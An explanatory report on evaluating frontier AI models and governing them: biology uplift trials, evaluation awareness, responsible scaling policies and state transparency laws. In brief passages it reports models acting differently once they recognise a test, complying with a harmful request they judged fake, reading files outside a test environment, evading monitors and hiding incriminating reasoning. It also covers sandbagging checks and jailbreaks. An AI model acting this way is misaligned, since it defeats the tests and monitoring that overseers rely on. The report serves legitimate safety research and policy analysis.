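The closest thing to a published limit eval in biology is a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Earlier hands-on studies had been very small. The participants in one of them, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), were Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a wet lab (one where people handle liquids and living cells).

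The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The core of the trial was a sequence of three tasks resembling steps in building a virus from its genetic code: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Participants received goals but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the filters that block dangerous biology were switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

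In the AI group, four people (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI considerably lowering the success rate or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

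The AI group did somewhat better on smaller steps. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The difference was just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. In the later tasks, a larger share of the AI group completed each of 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

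After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that AI helps at all. Because they chose this analysis after the trial, it deserves less weight than the planned comparison, but it makes better use of the data. The AI of mid-2025 most plausibly gave novices modest help, and the trial is fairly good evidence against a fivefold improvement on such tasks.

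A modest improvement in laboratory skill also doesn't translate directly into a higher risk of attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold improvement in a future version of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A would-be attacker must complete many steps that the trial left out, including obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

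### Why models do so much better on written questions

Before the trial began, OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) then tested how much models helped novices with problems that they could solve at a computer. The 57 participants were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert results.

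The comparison with experts was not entirely fair, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time. This doesn't affect the comparison between novices with and without AI. The interval for that comparison begins almost exactly where the interval for a typical laboratory task ends. The two measures of success are different, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

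The difference between written questions and laboratory work explains much of this. Whoever writes a question has already selected the relevant facts and phrased them in expert language, whereas novices in a laboratory have to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it and recognise a bad answer. Hong and colleagues found that models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Participants with AI ordered their first materials sooner, but they were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

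People also failed to get the full benefit of the models. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI working alone often did better than novices working with AI. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped. These findings suggest that practice or better software could increase the benefit even without a better model. But participants in the trial who used AI more did not succeed more often, so using it more would probably not be enough.

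Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported larger effects. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, compared with using the internet alone. The institute tested the plans' feasibility in a real laboratory. But writing a workable plan is different from carrying it out, and AI seems to help much more with the writing. AISI also found that some novices could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with AI, which is harder to reconcile with the trial. However, there was no comparison group, so the finding doesn't show how many would have succeeded without AI.

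Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the complicated chemistry needed to make an explosive, and argue that language models can explain much of what such a project requires. Making explosives is different from making viruses, and one success doesn't show how many other people tried and failed. But the example does show a limit of the trial, which measured what ordinary volunteers achieved in eight weeks, when the greater danger is a rare person willing to spend years.

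The models in the trial are also more than a year old. METR (2026), a post by one of the trial's authors, notes that developers released four new frontier models while the trial was running. A company usually has a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so it can't wait for an eight-week experiment. The post recommends running such trials about twice a year, separately from releases, to check whether the quick written tests are still a good guide. If a trial found a serious problem, the developer could tighten the safeguards on a model already in use, though not on an open-weight one.

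A trial with novices also can't settle how much AI helps experts, who may gain more from the same model because they are better at asking precise questions and spotting mistakes. METR expects trials with expert teams to be considerably harder to run, since experts are difficult to recruit and there is no standard way to score original research. Until someone runs such trials, the conclusion that Mythos 5.1 can't replace a leading specialist will depend mostly on opinions and written exercises.

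### When a model recognises the test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would in ordinary use. Models are increasingly good at telling the two apart. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which was which. They scored the answers by AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three large American developers scored highest in its family.

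Small details of the method can change these scores. The style of the model that produced a transcript affected how real the transcript seemed, and questions that worked well for one model sometimes worked badly for another. Li and colleagues corrected for both problems. Because they asked the models directly, their results show that models can recognise tests when prompted, but not how often models do so unprompted or whether they change their behaviour as a result. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examines these questions separately in 37 open models, and warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead if they don't specify which kind of awareness they measure.

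*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that unprompted signs of test recognition in GPT-5.2 were roughly 100 to 1,000 times as common in traditional alignment tests as in ordinary use, but at most 2.6 times as common in tests that simulated ordinary use. More realistic tests therefore help a great deal. But ordinary conversations rarely give a model the chance to do something catastrophic, such as copying its own weights, so testers still have to invent those situations, and invented situations are easier to recognise as tests.

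Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look safer. Anthropic examined an early version of Mythos 5.1 with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In one long conversation with a simulated user who needed emotional support, the tool's output described the exchange as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. The model behaved well. In other cases, the output indicated that the model had identified the situation as fake, and the model then went along with a harmful request it was supposed to refuse. Such a model might do the same in a real situation that it mistook for a test.

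In a test of ability, a model can hide what it can do, but it generally can't fake an ability it lacks. A high score on a hacking test is therefore worrying even if the model knew it was being tested, although the model could have cheated, which is one reason to read the transcripts. A low score is reassuring only if the model was trying. Anthropic looked for deliberate underperformance in 800 transcripts of biology and hacking tests and found no convincing signs of it. The company called this check lightweight, and another AI model did the grading, so a model that concealed its intentions well might have gone undetected.

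Good results on tests of tendencies lose the most value when a model can recognise tests. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, d in the formula above could be close to zero, and running the same test thousands of times would add little evidence. The evidence doesn't show that current models systematically do this. But as models get better at recognising tests, developers will need evidence from other sources, such as from monitoring models in real use and from better tools for reading their internal activity.

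### Who does the testing

Anthropic ran most of the tests on Mythos 5.1 itself. A developer has the model first and knows best how to get results from it, but it also has a commercial interest in the model passing. METR, an outside tester, examined the model's ability to do AI research, and its results were consistent with Anthropic's assessment that the risk was low. Another partner noticed the model exploiting a flaw to read files outside its test environment. Outside companies helped create several of the biology tests, but Anthropic did not report an independent review of its conclusions about biological weapons. Unless a law gives outside testers a right to examine a model, the developer largely decides what they see.

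Britain's AISI has the strongest record among the government bodies. It has run its own laboratory studies. Its free software for running evaluations, Inspect, is widely used, including by Zhang and colleagues. Two of its researchers helped write *EvalDetectBench*. AISI also gave Anthropic a better method for measuring how well a model can control what it writes in its visible reasoning.

The American body, CAISI, has much less money and depends on voluntary cooperation from developers, though as a government office it can use classified knowledge that private testers lack. IFP and Watney recommend a budget of at least $84 million a year. That would be about $457,000 for each of the 184 staff in IFP's plan, and it would also have to cover computing, laboratory work and outside contracts.

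The sum is large enough to change what CAISI could do. The trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million, so two such trials a year would take less than 5% of the proposed budget. METR reports that finding people was a bigger obstacle than money, because the trial needed four people's full attention for over a year. A larger permanent staff could run trials like this regularly and compare the results from year to year. But in the short time before a release, CAISI would still depend on quick tests and on how early the developer gave it access.

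## If-then commitments: tying test results to safeguards

An evaluation reduces risk only if somebody acts on the result. Before commercial pressure builds around a particular model, a developer can make an if-then commitment that settles how it will respond. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, described its usual form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment: if an AI model has ability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay releasing or even building the model if the safeguards need more time. Companies can adopt such rules voluntarily, and governments could enforce them.

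People who disagree about the danger can accept the same if-then commitment. Someone who expects AI to help with weapons next year expects the company to add safeguards soon, while a sceptic expects it to pay for little more than some tests. The commitment also gives test designers a specific question to answer and security staff a target to plan for.

### A worked example

In Karnofsky's main example, the capability threshold is an AI model's ability to coach a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

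Testers have to rely on substitute tasks, as Anthropic did in its biology tests. Karnofsky suggests finding good ones through an experiment in which a human expert plays a future AI model and advises novices by chat. The transcripts would show where novices get stuck, and testers could turn those problems into quick questions for real models. The developer should act when the results suggest the threshold is near, without waiting for proof that the model has crossed it.

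The rule then requires the developer to reliably prevent even determined users from getting the advice, including by jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into breaking its own rules. The developer must also store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them. A red team checks the protection against jailbreaks by attacking the system, and approves it only if the attacks fail.

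A developer that can't provide these safeguards must not release or even store the model. Karnofsky expects this to mean, in practice, pausing further development at the first warning signs.

The argument for such a rule has four premises: developers can name the dangerous ability in advance, tests will reveal when a model reaches it, the safeguards will be ready by then, and the developer will hold back if they aren't. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, so its record is the longest available for checking these premises.

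### Naming the threshold in advance

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records many changes to the company's thresholds. The first version required stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and keep itself running. In October 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level it had described, didn't justify those safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more testing. It also added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It split that threshold in two in March 2025 and revised the definition again in April and July 2026.

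Under the current definition, a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would meet the threshold. So would a doubling of the rate of AI progress, if automated research were plausibly a major cause. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, the gain would be about 81-fold. Under the July revision, the threshold would not be met if AI tools only made up for a slowdown from other causes and overall progress stayed steady. Anthropic admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

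Much of this is ordinary learning, since nobody in 2023 knew what the models of 2026 would be like. But a threshold or standard protects people less if the developer can change it as a model nears the threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic put its stricter safeguards into effect for the first time and also narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that would-be weapon makers were more likely to use a jailbreak. That is plausible, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether the company was correcting the standard or relaxing one it couldn't meet.

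### The grey zone

The safeguards Anthropic activated that month are called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). They combine stronger protection against jailbreaks, mainly for requests about chemical and biological weapons, with tighter security for the weights. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold. The company activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case for its new model, not because it had found the model to be dangerous.

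More than nine months later, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Karnofsky had joined the company in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy. Anthropic had made a considerable effort to find out, including a well-funded randomised trial. The trial with 153 novices was also too small to settle the matter.

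A model is in what Karnofsky calls the "grey zone" when its developer can't make a good case that the risk is low but can't convince most people that it's high either. A model can stay there for a long time, because weak tests that find nothing rule out little. A remaining chance of, say, 15% that a model has an ability that could help kill millions of people is too high to ignore, but it wouldn't persuade a sceptical government to halt an industry.

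METR's original proposal assumed that the evidence would be clearer. It allowed a cautious developer to continue if reckless competitors were racing ahead, but the developer had to say openly that its own work was no longer safe and that there were immediate catastrophic risks. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that companies would reach early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for such a warning to be believed. A developer that pauses as soon as the evidence becomes ambiguous takes on all the disadvantages of pausing and may seem to be raising a false alarm, but waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

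Some triggers are still useful in the grey zone. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards without proof of danger because they were manageable enough to adopt as a precaution. Uncertainty is a much bigger obstacle when the required response is to stop building new models for years.

### Whether the safeguards were ready

Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's protection against jailbreaks would be weaker without the policy. The policy led researchers to prioritize Constitutional Classifiers, AI filters that look for dangerous requests and answers. Other staff then had to build the filters into the company's products, keep them cheap, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and make sure partners selling access to the models used them too. People with other priorities cooperated because the company had publicly declared the goal.

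One critic who replied to Karnofsky doubted that the result was worth much. The critic estimated that anyone could still jailbreak essentially any model with about ten hours of effort. That would hardly delay someone seriously trying to build a biological weapon. The estimate is rough, because the critic had spent only about five hours on the question, but Karnofsky is also unsure whether the protection justified the work.

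Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years its models would cross the thresholds for the next level of safeguards, which called for protecting the weights from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or giving security so much priority that the effect would be similar. Because the goal seemed so hard to reach, it didn't create the urgency that ASL-3 had. The choice seemed to be between long shots that would probably waste resources and small improvements made in the hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

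It also put pressure on the people interpreting the tests, because Anthropic's policy would have required the company to slow down or stop if it declared that a model was over one of these lines. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements as a result. Even so, giving the people who interpret the tests a strong reason to prefer one answer is a serious flaw in the design.

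### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, no longer commits the company to this regardless of what others do. The policy now lists what Anthropic plans to do alone and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For automated AI research, it recommends that developers show that even attackers backed by leading states could not cause a catastrophe with their models. Anthropic's own plan is more modest, and includes experimental security projects and a complete record of important development work that AI systems search for signs of trouble.

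Two kinds of document replace the old commitments. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals meant to be ambitious but achievable. One goal was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders who try to earn Anthropic's rewards for finding them. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported success on 6 October 2026. That is encouraging, although Anthropic both chose the goal and judged the result.

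The other kind of document is a Risk Report, due every three to six months. It must assess the danger from the company's models, including some unreleased ones, and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues at length that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden faults that affect their behaviour everywhere. It lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The chief executive and one other officer approve these reports. Outside review is compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within Anthropic's governance, asks for it, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version omits important information.

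Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases. If a model crosses the automated research threshold and Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will hold the model back until it can strongly argue that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's own are worse. But it doesn't promise any delay if a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when companies are most likely to rush.

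That omission is deliberate. Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, and would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. A company that could still win the race may also be more persuasive when it calls for everyone to slow down. He also argues that a rigid promise can force a company to spend its effort on the wrong safeguard, because nobody knows in advance which ones will matter most. Pausing alone might still be right someday, but he doesn't think anyone can reliably specify the circumstances now.

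Anthropic has since made four smaller revisions. Version 3.1 clarified that the company may pause even when the policy doesn't require it, and version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust its power to request outside reviews. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December.

### The critics' replies

The critic who doubted the jailbreak protection also accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. The critic wrote that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that some had said it would pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers. The critic had told them that this standard was unachievable and that Anthropic would change it before having to meet it, as it did. The text of the policy had always allowed revisions. But Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the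 impression that it had made a binding commitment, and the episode is a good reason to discount any voluntary promise whose main burden comes later.

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, was more favourable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that admitting constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow. GovAI also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adopting anything like the Risk Reports.

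Some critics argue more broadly that evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research attracted money and talented staff largely on a theory that has now failed. The theory was that the groups would develop tests for dangerous abilities, and that companies and governments would commit to acting on the results. These critics say the tests never became clear enough and the commitments never became firm, so people concerned about AI should have pressed governments to slow its development directly.

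They are right that no government has built a system in which a test result automatically stops a developer. But less ambitious parts of the theory did better. Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal, and that many people were already interested in testing for dangerous abilities before anyone proposed these policies. Testing is still useful for warning governments and improving safeguards. Some laws now require developers to publish a safety framework, though that is far easier than requiring them to stop.

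On 9 November 2026, Anthropic stated with some uncertainty that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the company's threshold for the acceleration of AI research. The next day, it disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what current models had done. Both statements can be true because the definition counts acceleration the company expects as well as acceleration it has observed.

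A finding like this would have pointed towards a pause under the old policy. The new policy did not automatically require one, but soon afterwards, on 30 November, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This supports Karnofsky's claim that a flexible policy doesn't commit a company to carrying on regardless. However, a pause in general release is a smaller step than a pause in training, and outsiders couldn't have predicted it from the policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the pause, Anthropic's chief executive Amodei (2026) argues that keeping control of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Anthropic has been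 willing so far, but nothing in its policy would have stopped it from going ahead with general release.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the policies of twelve developers and lists capability thresholds among their shared elements. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of threshold. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes to severe harm, so the safeguards must also cover its development.

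Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centers on Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. In April 2026 the company added lower Tracked Capability Levels, which require it to assess and reduce significant risks earlier. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal body must approve a safety case (a documented argument that the model is safe enough) before the company can release the model widely.

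All three companies allow for the possibility that their rivals will be less careful. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). Google DeepMind acknowledges that its security measures will bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them. In theory, OpenAI's approach offers more protection than Anthropic's because OpenAI's requirements apply until it decides to relax them, but the least careful competitor could still set the standard for everyone.

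OpenAI had to apply its rule in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was over the threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. The uncertainty lasted only 25 days, probably because testers can watch a model carry out a real attack on software in a closed environment, which no one can safely do with a biological weapon.

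OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning, and limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. These steps are a partial counterexample to Karnofsky's prediction, made in February, that no frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. They are only a partial one because the delay was short and the threshold was not the only reason for slowing down, since a two-week pause in some training followed the attack on Hugging Face in July.

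The episode also exposed a gap in the rule. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of the 2025 version, noted that the framework did not yet specify how OpenAI would respond when a model reached a Critical threshold. OpenAI therefore had to work out many details of its response when it already had the model, and then decide for itself whether that response was enough. It had some good evidence. In one set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. In a test modelled on the July incident, the predecessor tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did.

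However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to, and that it was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. Monitoring that reasoning was one of the safeguards the release depended on. OpenAI's commitment clearly changed what the company did, but it gave outsiders no independent way to check that the safeguards were sufficient.

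### When the safeguards fail

These policies mostly cover what a company does to prevent harm. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that they neglect how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. Suppose a model copied itself out of a developer's computers but couldn't improve itself any further. Cloud companies, other developers and several government agencies might all need to act, and they could be discussing what to do for the first time. Mengesha attributes this gap to incentives, because each company pays for its own preparations while the benefits go to everyone.

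Other dangerous fields have ways to handle this problem. Nuclear regulators share a standard vocabulary for classifying accidents, and international health rules require governments to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. For AI, Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would all file if-then plans for the same set of imagined emergencies. Each organisation would state what would trigger its response, what it would do, and what resources it had set aside. The authority could then spot conflicts, such as two organisations that each expected the other to act. A company with a good plan might get lighter regulation or access to public computing, and one that failed to carry out its plan could forfeit a bond.

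The paper assumes that existing policies contain firm commitments to halt, but Anthropic's no longer did by the time the paper appeared in March 2026. This strengthens its main point, since a response plan matters more when companies may not stop in time. Mengesha also cites experiments in which groups had to contribute money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. When people didn't know exactly where the dangerous threshold lay, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted it to succeed. A registry would reduce uncertainty about what others planned to do, but a company could still dispute that its model had crossed a threshold and try to keep its bond. The authority would need access to the company's test results to enforce the plans.

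## Transparency: who is told what about a system

Mengesha's registry, like almost any other arrangement for holding developers to their promises, would need access to companies' test results. Outsiders can learn about a model from what the developer publishes, from its confidential reports to government, from an auditor who inspects the company, or from an employee who reports a concern. These four channels reach different people, and some are much more burdensome for the developer or much harder to check than others.

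### Publication

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), took effect in January 2026 and relies heavily on publication. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

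Each large developer must publish a framework describing how it tests models for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside assessors. With every new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model plays a specified part, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

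Anyone can read these documents, including competitors. Writing them takes little extra work for a company that already publishes system cards, because the law accepts those. But the company takes on a legal risk, since California's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. If-then commitments therefore gain some legal force when a developer puts them in its framework. The developer can still weaken the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

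Outside readers can spot contradictions and compare one version with the next. But they mostly have to trust the results, because they can't rerun a biology test on a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests.

### Confidential reports

Companies often use a model internally before they release it, and a report published at release comes too late to warn anyone about that period. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the public can't obtain the reports through a records request.

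The report takes the developer some staff time and carries a small risk of a leak. The officials who read it know more than the public does, but they can't check it much better, because they see a summary that the company wrote and SB 53 gives them no right to examine the model.

### Outside audits

An auditor can look at the original test results, question staff and compare what the company did with what it promised. The most detailed proposal for such audits is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues on 23 July. The bill went to two committees that day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it has not become law.

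The bill would require two kinds of audit. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would have to hire an outsider each year to check whether it had followed its own framework. For companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, a licensed "independent verification organization" would also judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. This second audit is important because a company could fully comply with a framework that is too weak. The organization would report at least every six months.

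It is also much harder to do well. The verifier would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate those probabilities, so two competent verifiers could easily disagree. The bill deals with this by making each verifier submit its methods to the Commerce Department before getting a licence.

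Audits are a greater burden on developers than the other channels. Developers pay the auditor's fees, give up staff time, and let outsiders see their secrets, although they may restrict note-taking or insist that auditors work on the company's premises. Developers would also choose their own auditors, which gives an auditor who hopes to be hired again a reason to be lenient. To limit this, the bill would prohibit either side in the yearly audit from having a financial interest in the other, and payment couldn't depend on the result. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether licensed verifiers were still independent of the industry.

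Another provision, however, removes most of a licensed verifier's financial reason to be careful. If a model causes a catastrophe, victims could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms would take on the work, since liability for a single engineered pandemic could bankrupt any of them. The main threat to a careless verifier would be losing its licence, which the Commerce Department would have to revoke if the verifier approved inadequate safeguards without warning about the problem.

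CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reports that an earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed them. Illinois included an outside audit in its law, SB 315, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* identifies this as the main difference from the California and New York laws. California has since passed two laws that prepare for audits: SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Massachusetts legislators have also considered a provision on independent evaluators, but as of 22 October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed only California, New York and Illinois as having enacted laws on frontier AI.

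### Protected disclosure by employees

An employee may know that the company dropped an inconvenient test or ignored a warning, which an auditor might never find out. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that it has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The law protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not to a newspaper.

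Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company. Whoever files a report gets monthly updates on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors see the reports every quarter, except any that accuse them. In court, an employee who claims to have been punished for reporting has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. An honest company has to do little beyond notifying staff and running a working complaints system.

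The law's biggest weakness is that it protects so few people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility from employees in general to those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A data-centre engineer who notices a model switching off its monitoring software might not qualify.

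That engineer would still have some protection under California's older whistleblower law, which covers employees who report suspected violations of the law, including SB 53. It doesn't cover reports of practices that are dangerous but legal, which is a serious gap in a field with so few laws. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would cover reports of security vulnerabilities and dangers to public safety as well as legal violations.

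### What developers could disclose

IFP sorts the information that would help outsiders into five categories:

1. General abilities and the science of AI, such as how well internal models handle long or messy tasks, and how much a given increase in computing power improves a model.
2. Ability to do AI research, including coding, designing experiments, choosing between hypotheses and managing a project.
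3. The company's own automation, such as which research tasks it gives to AI, how often people review the work, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones.
4. Risk practices and incidents.
5. Documents that state how the company intends its models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude.

US law requires very little disclosure in the first three categories. IFP would keep disclosure in them voluntary and make publication compulsory only for risk management and intended behaviour, with incident reports going to the government. It notes that companies used to be more open about the science. OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training and data in detail in 2020, and Google published detailed findings on the effects of scale in 2022.

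Voluntary disclosure is unreliable for the third category, which would probably give the earliest warning that AI research was becoming fully automated. OpenAI chose to publish its figures on how much research its agents complete unaided, and it could stop as soon as the figures became alarming or commercially valuable. A confidential report to government would be a sensible compromise, since it would show officials the trend without revealing it to competitors.

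Requirements for the fifth category are further along in Europe. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) explains that companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to describing their models' intended behaviour. IFP thinks the United States would need a new law to require the same.

### The laws compared

The three state laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms, according to MultiState. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* notes that New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adds an oversight office. The act takes effect in January 2027. The EU Code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

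| Law | What is disclosed | To whom | How fast | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework; report on each new model | Public | Model report by release; framework changes within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an authority such as the police | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries every three months | $1 million per violation |
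| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework; safety incidents | Public; state officials | Incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as the other states, plus an outside audit | Public; state officials; auditor | Close to the other state laws | Close to the other state laws |
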